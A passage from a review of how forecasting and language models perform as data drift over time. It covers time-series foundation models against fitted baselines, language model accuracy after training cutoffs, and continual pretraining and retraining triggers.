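Most pretrained forecasters outranked the statistical models on both measures, but Toto came last on squared error and TimesFM-2.5 ranked below ARIMA on CRPS. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 lead the static benchmarks on CRPS, and Wen and colleagues attribute their lower ranks here to poor robustness to drift. Wen and colleagues' later results make this doubtful, because first place on CRPS alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS in four weekly rankings that run mostly through July. A scoring problem could also produce the June pattern. When a model supplies no quantiles, the benchmark treats its single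 forecast as certain, which would lower the CRPS rank of a model with accurate point forecasts.

Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, fixed the design and analysis before running any pretrained model. The study compared three pretrained models (Chronos-2 and two sizes of Mistral AI's Timestral) with two fitted ones (boosted trees and seasonal ARIMA). Each predicted the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, four days ahead in nine Norwegian and Swedish price zones. Across forecasts from 361 starting days in 2025, the pretrained models' average percentage error was 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower than that of either fitted model. All three pretrained models beat seasonal ARIMA in every zone.

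However, the fitted models were at a disadvantage. Their training data ended in December 2023, so their parameters were one to two years old during the test. Seasonal ARIMA also received only the latest 45 days of data before each forecast, while the pretrained models received about 341 days. The result is good evidence that a pretrained forecaster beats a fitted model that nobody has refitted, but yearly refitting might have narrowed the gap.

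Nicolaysen repeated the test on 14 starting days after Timestral's release in October 2026. The differences in percentage error were similar in size, but with so few days the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 points. The pretrained models clearly beat seasonal ARIMA on CRPS. ARIMA scored 1.42, Chronos-2 1.12, and Timestral 1.11 with 5 million parameters and 1.07 with 209 million. Part of the gap may be due to badly calibrated ARIMA intervals, which assume a normal distribution. Making Timestral about 40 times larger reduced its score by only 3%.

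### One household's electricity

Karaouli and colleagues also compared a pretrained forecaster with a small network on real data, the daily electricity use of one home in 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned TimesFM-2.0, which has 500 million parameters, and trained SAMFormer, a transformer with 49,500 parameters, from scratch. Both models received 128 days and predicted the next 128. SAMFormer's mean absolute error was 4.28, averaged over five training runs, and TimesFM's was 4.49.

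A model with one ten-thousandth of the parameters therefore did about 5% better. But TiRex, without any fitting, had an error of 3.78 with the same context and horizon. If all these scores come from the same test days, the small network beat one pretrained forecaster and lost to another. Each example spans 256 days, so two years contain fewer than three non-overlapping examples, and the ranking could easily change with another household or year. Karaouli and colleagues used TimesFM's default learning rate for both models and did not report results for a tuned ARIMA or smoothing model.

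### Stock returns

The clearest case for small fitted models comes from finance. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025, revised November 2026), Rahimikia, Ni and Wang predicted the next day's return on American shares from 2001 to 2023. Each year they refitted CatBoost on all returns since 1990, using settings chosen once at the start. They used Chronos and TimesFM in three ways: as released, fine-tuned each year on returns, and trained from scratch each year on returns alone.

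In the table, each forecast uses the previous 512 trading days. R-squared compares the model with a constant forecast of zero. The Sharpe ratio is a trading strategy's average return divided by its volatility, annualized. Each day, the strategy buys the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and bets against the 10% with the lowest. Returns are calculated before trading costs.

| Model | R-squared, % | Direction correct, % | Sharpe ratio |
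|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, refitted yearly | −0.03 | 51.16 | 6.39 |
| Chronos, 710 million parameters, as released | −1.37 | 51.01 | 2.92 |
| The same, fine-tuned yearly | −1.89 | 50.27 | −0.32 |
| Chronos, 46 million, from scratch yearly | −0.59 | 51.36 | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, 500 million, as released | −2.80 | 49.82 | −0.18 |
| The same, fine-tuned yearly | −146.79 | 49.97 | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, 20 million, from scratch yearly | −14.75 | 51.12 | 3.61 |

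CatBoost had the best R-squared and Sharpe ratio, even though the public versions of Chronos and TimesFM may have been pretrained on some of the test period. Fine-tuning gave these two models the same recent returns that CatBoost received, so old training data can't fully explain their poor results. The networks trained from scratch produced much better trading signals despite being far smaller, which suggests that pretraining on other kinds of series was a poor starting point. However, Rahimikia and colleagues fine-tuned with the developers' default settings, and better settings might have helped.

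Context is less useful here because returns are mostly noise. Suppose a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% and an average of 0.04%, or about 10% a year. An average estimated from 512 days has a standard error of 2/√512, or about 0.09%, which is twice the true average. A forecast therefore depends heavily on patterns learned in pretraining. With only five days of context, released Chronos had an R-squared of −47% and a Sharpe ratio of −4.0, so it tended to rank shares in the reverse of the correct order. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the model extrapolated recent movements, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. CatBoost could learn the reversal from up to 131 million past returns.

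The lead does not always hold. Toto, another public forecaster, reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 without any financial training, despite an R-squared of −111%. The 20-million-parameter TimesFM reached 7.62 when foreign returns and company characteristics were added to its training data, compared with 6.39 for CatBoost. Replacing the characteristics with artificial series gave similar gains. When the strategy weighted shares by company size, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.32 for CatBoost and 1.04 for the small Chronos. Much of the apparent profit therefore came from smaller companies. Every strategy in the study's cost comparison lost money when trading costs were 0.4%.

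Pretrained forecasters did better than networks fitted to one share at a time in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026), which predicted the returns of five large American companies over the next 20 trading days. The pretrained models won 8 of 10 tasks, although the tasks were really five pairs, since each company appeared once with ordinary returns and once with logarithmic ones. A small transformer fitted to Meta's returns won both of Meta's tasks. Only two pretrained models significantly beat a constant forecast of zero, each on one company. A network fitted to a single share's history has the same problem with noise as a pretrained forecaster with the same history as its context, and it lacks the millions of returns from other shares that CatBoost learned from.

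## Finished language models observed after their training cutoff

Most users can't retrain a language model on text from different years, but they can test whether it scores lower on questions dated after its training cutoff. These tests cover the largest commercial models, which the pretraining experiments do not. However, the questions change along with the dates, so a lower score on newer questions may mean that the model's knowledge is out of date, that the newer questions are harder, or that the model had memorised the answers to the older ones.

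### Scores that depend on the year of the test

Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, on two datasets of texts with known dates. In SCIDOCA, the model reads a paragraph from a scientific paper dated between 2012 and 2025, with the citations blanked out, and matches each blank to a paper from a list. In StreamingQA, the model answers questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 without seeing the articles. Both models' scores fell as the scientific papers became more recent and rose as the news articles did.

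These trends mostly reflect changes in the tests. GPT-5.6 dates from 2026, so all of the news articles and probably most of the papers are older than its cutoff. SCIDOCA's list contains the papers cited anywhere in the source paper, so the task gets harder if newer papers cite more references.

The same study covers 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Six can also write out their reasoning before answering, which makes 19 versions. The study tests them on 12 dated tests on subjects such as patents, court decisions and software vulnerabilities. Older test results predicted a model's next score less accurately, and the largest errors grew the most. As the age of the result rose from 1 month to 48, the 90th-percentile error grew by 2.5 points.

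### Forecasting the next score

Thomas and colleagues treated each model's past scores as a time series and tried to predict the next value, whereas a benchmark usually reports one average over all its questions, whatever their dates. The table gives the average error of these predictions in points.

| Prediction | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
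| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest score reduced the error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. Chronos-2 did best on both, though exponential smoothing came close.

Sampling noise probably explains why the latest score does relatively badly on monthly data. Several of the datasets have 10,000 examples a year, or about 830 a month. If a model gets 60% of them right, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for a yearly score and 1.7 points for a monthly one. Smoothing averages out some of this noise.

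Most of the 12 datasets provide little evidence about how models perform after their cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates, provides more. Across 28 models, predicting the next monthly score from the latest one gave an average error of 8.5 points, compared with 15.5 for the historical average. When Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's cutoff, for both the history and the prediction, the latest score still gave 39% less error than the historical average. Recent results therefore predict better even when a model can't have seen any of the problems in training.

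### Choosing a model when rankings reverse

Old results can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. On Wild-Time's task of classifying research papers by title, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had the highest historical average in all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict. But Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, which wrote out its reasoning, was the best model in 10 of those years. Llama's average stayed high because it had led in the early years.

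Here a model overtook one more than twice its size, but the two also differ in family, training data and use of reasoning. Thomas and colleagues also show two sizes of model from the same family swapping rank between years, so a difference in family can't explain that reversal. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. The papers in Wild-Time end in 2022, before either model came out, so passing its training cutoff isn't why the Llama model lost its lead. A change in the mix of papers is a more likely cause.

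For yearly choices, methods that take dates into account roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. For monthly choices, choosing by the latest score identified the best model less often than choosing by the historical average, even though the latest score predicted accuracy with smaller errors. This can happen because an error shared by every model doesn't change their ranking. Suppose two models will score 70% and 68% next month. Forecasts of 60% and 58% are both off by 10 points but still put the better model first, while forecasts of 68.5% and 69.5% are both off by only 1.5 points but put the worse model first.

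After Thomas and colleagues removed the error common to all models, the latest monthly score's advantage over the historical average fell from 20% to 3%. Chronos-2's advantage fell from 38% to 23%, and Chronos-2 did improve monthly choices.

### Questions written from the daily news

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built Daily Oracle, a benchmark that tests how well models predict events. Each day, a language model turns six news articles into questions that someone could have asked before publication, such as which streaming service would offer a certain film by May 2024. Another step removes ambiguous or overly obvious questions. The study uses 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

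Without access to news articles, the models' average accuracy fell over that period from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for five of the eight models. Guessing would score 25% on these questions.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
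| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Mar 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Jul 2024 | 47.9 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.3 |

The decline begins well before the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 points lower on data from 2023 than on data from 2021, although its training data ran into 2024. Many models then declined faster after their cutoffs. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.2% per year before its cutoff and 18.5% per year after it. On true-or-false questions, however, its accuracy fell faster before the cutoff (5.8% per year) than after it (2.0%).

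Dai and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a wrong answer, which exaggerates the loss of knowledge. Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, fell from 57.8% to 36.0% on true-or-false questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the two Mistral AI models, the average yearly score on these questions fell by 9.5 points between 2020 and 2024, compared with 11.9 points for all eight models.

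All the models' scores also began to fall faster around September 2021, even though their cutoffs differ by almost three years. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because many training corpora contain more text from before that date. But the questions may also have become harder, which would lower every model's score at once. GPT-3.5, whose own cutoff is September 2021, helped screen the questions until September 2024, and it may have screened questions about later events differently. Most models' scores fell somewhat even when the models were given the article containing the answer, which also suggests that the questions changed.

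### Earlier tests on forecasts and tweets

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, which takes its questions from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. A typical question asks which range a president's approval rating will fall into on a given date. Most models' accuracy was already declining gradually before their release, as in Daily Oracle.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models decline faster, but that depends on how decline is measured. GPT-4o scored 62% on questions from before its release and 39% on those from July and August 2024. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, fell from 48% to 28%. The larger model lost more percentage points (23 against 20) but a smaller share of its score (37% against 42%), and it scored higher in both periods.

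The mix of questions also varied a lot. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 36% in March and April 2024 and 47% in the following two months, even though its training data had become more out of date. The scores from before release include questions whose answers were already in the training data, so part of each drop occurs because the models can no longer rely on remembered answers.

The same study measures how well open models predict new text. On Wikipedia articles, larger models' predictions worsened faster (a correlation of 0.50 between size and the rate of decline), while on BBC news size mattered less. The Wikipedia result is hard to attribute to the models becoming outdated, because 98% of a sample of the supposedly new articles were about historical matters.

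In LongEval, a 2023 competition, classifiers labelled tweets from three years as positive or negative. The training data was about 50,000 tweets from 2016. *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis* (Medina-Alias and Şimşek, 2023) compared models of different sizes on this task. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Model | Parameters | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
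| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 125 million | 72.7 | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 355 million | 74.2 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 222 million | 73.8 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 737 million | 74.7 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 1.3 billion | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 6.7 billion | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3, prompted without examples | 175 billion | 70.6 | 63.2 | 64.7 |

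Size had no consistent effect on how much a model lost between 2016 and 2021. The larger versions of T5 and fine-tuned GPT-3 lost less than the smaller versions, but the larger RoBERTa lost more than the smaller one.

Much of the loss seems to have little to do with old training labels. The largest GPT-3, in the last row, received no labelled tweets, yet its score fell by 7.4 points between 2016 and 2018, more than any fine-tuned model's. The 2018 tweets were probably just harder to classify. Most of the models did better on tweets from 2021 than on tweets from 2018, which wouldn't happen if ageing were the only cause.

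### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Giving the same questions to two models with different training cutoffs can separate the effect of outdated training data from that of harder questions. If both scores fall together, the questions probably became harder, but if only the score of the model with the earlier cutoff falls, the cause is more likely to be what it didn't see in training.

Daily Oracle's yearly scores allow a rough comparison between a model that has passed its training cutoff and one that hasn't. Between 2022 and 2023, GPT-4 passed its cutoff and lost 10.4 points on multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data covered all of 2023, lost 5.0 points on the same questions, about half as much. But on true-or-false questions, GPT-4 didn't decline that year, while Claude lost 3.7 points, so the comparison doesn't give a consistent estimate of the effect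 of passing the cutoff.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using questions from forecasting tournaments. It reports Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

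On questions that closed in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that closed after both models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23, so DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions doesn't come from greater general ability. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on questions from after them, so the two sets were about equally hard for people.

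DeepSeek's advantage comes mostly from knowing the outcomes, even though the researchers had told the models to use only information from before 2023. Losing that advantage is different from becoming worse at prediction, but a simple comparison of scores before and after a cutoff doesn't separate the two.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found no such loss on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff in March 2025, improved from a Brier score of 0.211 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.183 on those resolved from 30 June 2025. The later questions seem to have been easier, because two Qwen2.5 models, for which the paper treats both periods as later than the cutoff, improved by similar amounts. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 0.264 to 0.234 and the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.231 to 0.210.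 Compared with these models, Claude Opus 4.1 lost little or no accuracy after its cutoff. The other three Claude models in the study have cutoffs in July 2025 or later, so the later questions include some from before their cutoffs.

### Looking for a break at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff are not enough to determine how much it gained from memorised outcomes. If a model gets 80% of the earlier questions right and 70% of the later ones, the ten-point gap could come from memorisation, from knowing more about the earlier period, or from any mixture of the two.

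The timing of a drop in accuracy helps identify its cause, because memorised answers stop at the cutoff, while general knowledge should go out of date gradually. If the model scores 80% just before its cutoff and 72% just after it, the 8-point drop suggests that it had memorised some of the earlier answers. A further decline to 66% over the next year could come from ageing knowledge or harder questions, and telling these apart requires a second model.

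Zhang and Stadie found that, relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench dropped by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model's score dropped significantly at the other's cutoff, as it would have if the drops came from a change in the difficulty of the problems.

On forecasting questions, GPT-5.5 had the clearest break. Its advantage over earlier models' archived forecasts shrank by 0.078 in Brier score at its December 2025 cutoff. In a separate test, none of four models had a significant break at its own cutoff when compared with models whose cutoffs came later, but the test could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports larger jumps, about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but it used quarterly scores and had no control model.

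Zhang and Stadie tested whether five leading models forecast less well as time passed after their training cutoffs. To exclude memorised answers, they kept only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They compared each forecast with the human crowd's forecast on the same question to allow for difficulty. Four of the five models did better against the crowd on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061, as they would if their knowledge were going out of date. But the differences largely disappeared in all five models when the tests covered the same months, so the choice of months may explain much of the apparent ageing.

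### When the wording or the date misleads

Whether accuracy drops after a model's training cutoff can depend on the form of the question. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. Across eight models, accuracy on these questions was 2.2 points higher after the cutoff than before it. On a fill-in-the-blank test made from abstracts in the same collection, the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. Having memorised a sentence helps a model much more with filling in a blank than with answering a rewritten question.

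Recent models can also do worse on new material from before their training cutoffs. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all scored lower on the newest puzzles, although those puzzles date from before the models' stated cutoffs, which extend to June 2026. The newest puzzles may be harder. The drops may also be due to chance, since the newest group has only 56 puzzles and most of the drops across the nine models tested are within the margin of error.

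Testing for a break also requires knowing the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the date its developer states, and recommends using the release date as a safe upper limit. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from answers to dated questions, found two or three separate breaks in some models. After the last break, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters refused 13% of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%. If refusals count as errors, a model that refuses to answer when it lacks the information can appear to lose accuracy faster than one that guesses.

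*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) points out that when models come from different companies, knowing the model almost always tells you its cutoff, so the effect of the cutoff is hard to separate from the effects of the models' other differences. The effect of size is also hard to isolate. In Daily Oracle, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had nearly the same cutoff, and GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by far more points, but the two also differ in training data, fine-tuning and starting accuracy.

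## Trials of retraining and continued training

Developers can update an outdated model by training it again with newer data, starting from either random weights or the existing ones. They can use the whole history or only a recent window, and change every weight or just a few. They can train on a schedule or when a monitor detects a change. The compute each option requires depends on the size of the model.

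### Learning from each document after predicting it

Dynamic evaluation updates a language model on a stream of documents in date order. The model first predicts document D and receives its score. It then takes a gradient step that makes the document more probable:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(D_t;\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the document's negative log-probability and α for the step size. The model predicts each document, and is scored on it, before the update.

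Lazaridou and colleagues applied this to their 287-million-parameter model, which they had trained on text up to September 2017. They took several steps per document. The table gives perplexity on documents from 2018 and 2019. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its outputs.

| What the updates change | Parameters changed | WMT news | CustomNews | arXiv abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
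| Word embeddings | 52 million | 22.32 | 21.21 | 22.27 |
| Biases | 198,000 | 22.16 | 20.96 | 21.24 |
| Everything | 287 million | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |
| Control trained on text up to 2019, no updates | 0 | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |

On both news corpora, updating all the parameters closed about a fifth of the gap between the old model and the control. Updating only the biases, which make up less than 0.1% of the parameters, did nearly as well. This saves memory, but each training step still requires a forward and backward pass through most of the network.

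The gain was much larger on the 287 newly frequent words, such as "Novichok". Perplexity on them fell from 109.7 to 66.3. If the test articles were of average length, these words make up about 0.7% of the text but account for about a quarter of the improvement on WMT. Perplexity on a new word's first appearance in an article fell from 695 to 357, so the model was learning such words from earlier articles, not just copying them from earlier in the same article.

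The updates used only the test documents, a thousand a month. For WMT, that is roughly a twentieth of the amount of 2018 and 2019 text that the control was trained on, so updating on a full news stream might close more of the gap. On arXiv, the old model overtook the control after about a week of updates, or a few hundred abstracts. So few abstracts can't contain much of what changed in two years, so part of that gain probably came from a better fit to abstracts in general. The size of that part is unknown because the control was not updated in the same way.

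The updated model also predicted text from before 2018 less well than the original did, and the decline was larger for older text.

### Continual pretraining and replay

Mixing old data into the updates, known as replay, is the usual remedy for forgetting. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested it in *TiC-LM* on 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then continued training it on the later months, dividing the rest of the 440-billion-token total equally among them.

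The simplest method trains each month only on new pages. The learning rate starts each month at the same peak and decays along a cosine curve. The best peak was a thirtieth of the initial pretraining peak. A variant also lowers the peak from month to month. With half replay, half of each month's tokens come from the new crawl and the rest come evenly from all earlier crawls. With equal replay, every crawl so far gets the same share, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the tokens are new.

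The alternative, retraining from scratch about every two years, took seven models and 1.16 trillion tokens and used 2.6 times as much computation. The table gives each method's loss minus that of a reference model trained on all months together, averaged over the months before, at and after each training cutoff.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
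| New data only, falling peak | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, falling peak | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal replay | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Continued training with half replay and a falling peak learning rate did as well as repeated retraining when tested on earlier months, and better on current and later months. Some of the negative values arise because the continually trained models eventually saw twice as many tokens as the reference. With a total of 220 billion tokens, the same method did worse than retraining on all three measures.

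Replay mainly protects performance on old pages. Training on new data alone did best on later months, which matter most to someone deploying a model, but only by a small margin. Losses of 0.145 and 0.154 correspond to perplexities about 16% and 17% above the reference. These averages include months up to 11 years ahead, so they overstate the loss a user would see between monthly updates.

Whether replay helps also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on documentation for the Python libraries NumPy, which dates from 1995, and PyTorch, which dates from 2016. Half replay reduced the excess loss on current NumPy documentation from 0.070 to 0.038, but increased it on PyTorch from −0.002 to 0.032, because many of the replayed pages predate PyTorch. Half replay also improved results on answers to mathematics questions but worsened them on answers to programming questions.

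### A recent window or the whole history

Thomas and colleagues pretrained 411-million-parameter models on either all FineWeb text up to a cutoff or only the text from the five years before it, then measured perplexity on text from the following year. Using only the recent text usually gave better results on FineWeb and on PubMed, a database of medical papers, but neither choice had a clear advantage on arXiv.

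A shorter window usually leaves fewer training examples, but that hardly mattered here, since five years of web text contain far more than the 8.2 billion tokens each model used. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of recency when data are plentiful. A firm with a few thousand labelled examples could easily find that a shorter window makes its predictions worse.

Testing on the latest year's text from the target subject identified the better of the two mixtures in 97% of cases. On FineWeb, testing on five-year-old text identified it in only 51% of cases, no better than chance.

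The researchers then continued each model's training on 1.6 million tokens of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year, about 0.02% of the amount used in pretraining. Text from the latest year always gave the best results on the following year's PubMed papers, but did so in only 12 of 18 cases on arXiv. At every cutoff, five-year-old text gave worse results than current text on both PubMed and arXiv.

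Recency also matters when labels cost money. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to identify the type of programming weakness behind a reported security flaw. They compared equal numbers of labelled reports drawn either from all earlier years or from the latest year only. The recent reports gave better average accuracy in all 20 combinations of test year and number of labels, by 2.63 percentage points on average. Because the comparison used equal numbers of labels, a team that already has old labels may still do best by keeping them and adding new ones.

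### Whether the order of past periods helps

A continual method trains on past periods in sequence. A simpler method trains on all the old data at once, then fine-tunes on the latest period. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) compares 16 methods for learning from a sequence of periods, using small image networks trained from scratch. It tests them on six sequences. Five are artificial, each with 20,000 images, of which only 4,000 come from the last period. The sixth consists of the yearbook portraits, divided by decade.

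The table shows accuracy on the last period, in percent, averaged over 12 network designs.

| Changes between periods | Last period only | All periods pooled | Pool old data, then fine-tune | Fine-tune on each period in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, swapped labels, rotation | 54 | 51 | 58 | 59 |
| Rotation, noise, swapped labels | 54 | 19 | 61 | 61 |
| Three rotations, direction set by the label | 59 | 57 | 63 | 63 |
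| Red tint, three times | 55 | 65 | 67 | 66 |
| New kinds of object, three times | 40 | 48 | 51 | 53 |
| Yearbook portraits | 82 | 86 | 89 | 94 |

Training in order made almost no difference on the artificial sequences. It was 5 points better on the portraits, but a method that ignores the order reached 93% on them by training the output layer first and then the whole network. No method was within two points of the best on every sequence. Similarly, none of Wild-Time's 13 methods was reliable across tasks.

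The second row is an extreme case of concept drift, because the labels change meaning just before the last period. A network trained on all the data at once mostly learns the old labels and scores 19%, far worse than one trained only on the new data. A network trained on the old data and then fine-tuned on the new data scores 61%, 7 points better than using the new data alone. Old examples with outdated labels can still teach a network useful features, as long as the newest data determine the final output.

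### Schedules and triggers

A retraining policy determines when a model is retrained. Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2023) used Modyn, a system for running such policies, to compare schedules with triggers that respond to the data. Their drift trigger needs no labels. It uses the latest model to convert incoming examples into vectors, then compares a window of recent vectors with a window saved at the last retraining. Training starts if the distance between the distributions of the two windows exceeds a threshold.

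On the yearbook portraits, fine-tuning every year took 75 updates and gave an average accuracy of 93.1%. Fine-tuning every third year took 26 updates and gave 92.8%, so the 49 extra updates added only 0.3 points. Fine-tuning only when one drift trigger fired took 8 updates and gave 90.1%.

A version that sets its own threshold reached 92.7% with 14 updates. It starts training when the latest distance is in the top 5% of the previous 15. Even without drift, a new value will be the highest of 16 about once in 16 checks, so this trigger partly acts as a schedule. A five-year schedule, with about 15 updates, scored 92.4%.

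Triggers that update a model when its accuracy drops need labeled data, and the number of updates is sensitive to the triggers' settings. When Böther and colleagues classified arXiv titles, an accuracy threshold of 75% caused 154 updates, while a threshold of 70% caused only 12.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, studied false alarms and delays in 3,933 simulated runs with a linear classifier. In the artificial data, the correct rule changes after 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and each policy can retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One trigger retrains when the error rate over the last 200 examples exceeds 27%. The true error rate before the change is about 23.8%, but the rate measured over 200 examples has a standard error of 3 points, so about one window in seven exceeds the threshold by chance. The first 5,000 examples contain 25 non-overlapping windows, enough for three or four false alarms,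 and overlapping windows allow more. The trigger can therefore use up a small retraining budget before the rule changes.

A stricter trigger can instead miss gradual change. ADWIN, a common drift detector, splits its window of recent errors in two and signals drift if the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain. With a window of 500 examples and Dasari's false-alarm setting, two equal halves have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points. If the error rate jumps from 24% to 50%, the detector can react after about 50 examples. If the same rise is spread evenly over 1,000 examples, the halves never differ by more than about 6.5 points, so the detector may miss the whole change.

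Even after a correct alarm, the old model makes all the predictions until a new one is ready, which takes 520 examples in the slowest of the study's main settings. An early alarm also leaves few examples of the new rule to train on. Delays can also halve the number of scheduled updates. If retraining is due every 500 examples but takes 520, the second run comes due while the first is still in progress and is skipped, and the same happens to every second run after that.

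Periodic retraining beat both triggers after sudden and gradual changes, by 9 to 16 points on the artificial data. The triggers did better only when the data switched back and forth between two rules. When the classifier also took a small gradient step after every labelled example, none of the policies was meaningfully better than never retraining. That last result depends on a simple model and immediate labels, and labels for fraud or loan data are rarely immediate.

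Inputs can also change without making a model less accurate. In a fraud dataset, Dasari found that 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly by the second half, but accuracy did not consistently fall. A monitor based only on input changes could trigger many unnecessary updates on this dataset.

### What an update costs by size

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 3 billion parameters takes three times as much computation as training one with 1 billion on the same text. The larger model could make up for this by needing less new text. Li and colleagues trained both sizes on 220 billion tokens and compared each with a reference model of the same size. The table shows the excess loss when training on new data only.

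| Parameters | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.079 | 0.026 | 0.154 |
| 3 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |

When trained on the same amount of new text, the two models stayed equally close to their references on the current month. The larger model lost less performance on earlier months, but on later months its perplexity was 17.5% above its reference, compared with 16.6% for the smaller model. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether decay depends on model size, because each model is compared with a reference of its own size. The difference on later months is small but greater than the variation between repeated runs. However, the smaller model was trained on about 220 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 73, so the amount of training may explain the difference.

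Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, measured how many training steps it takes to change a single fact in a model. They pretrained models on invented biographies in which people change jobs and cities, with the records either shuffled or in date order. They then trained a small set of added weights on one new sentence until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the rival answer. The table shows the median number of steps.

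| Parameters | Changed fact, shuffled | Changed fact, date order | New person, shuffled | New person, date order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 88 | 51 | 59 | 37 |
| 350 million | 116 | 50 | 65 | 31.5 |
| 682 million | 118 | 49 | 63.5 | 29 |

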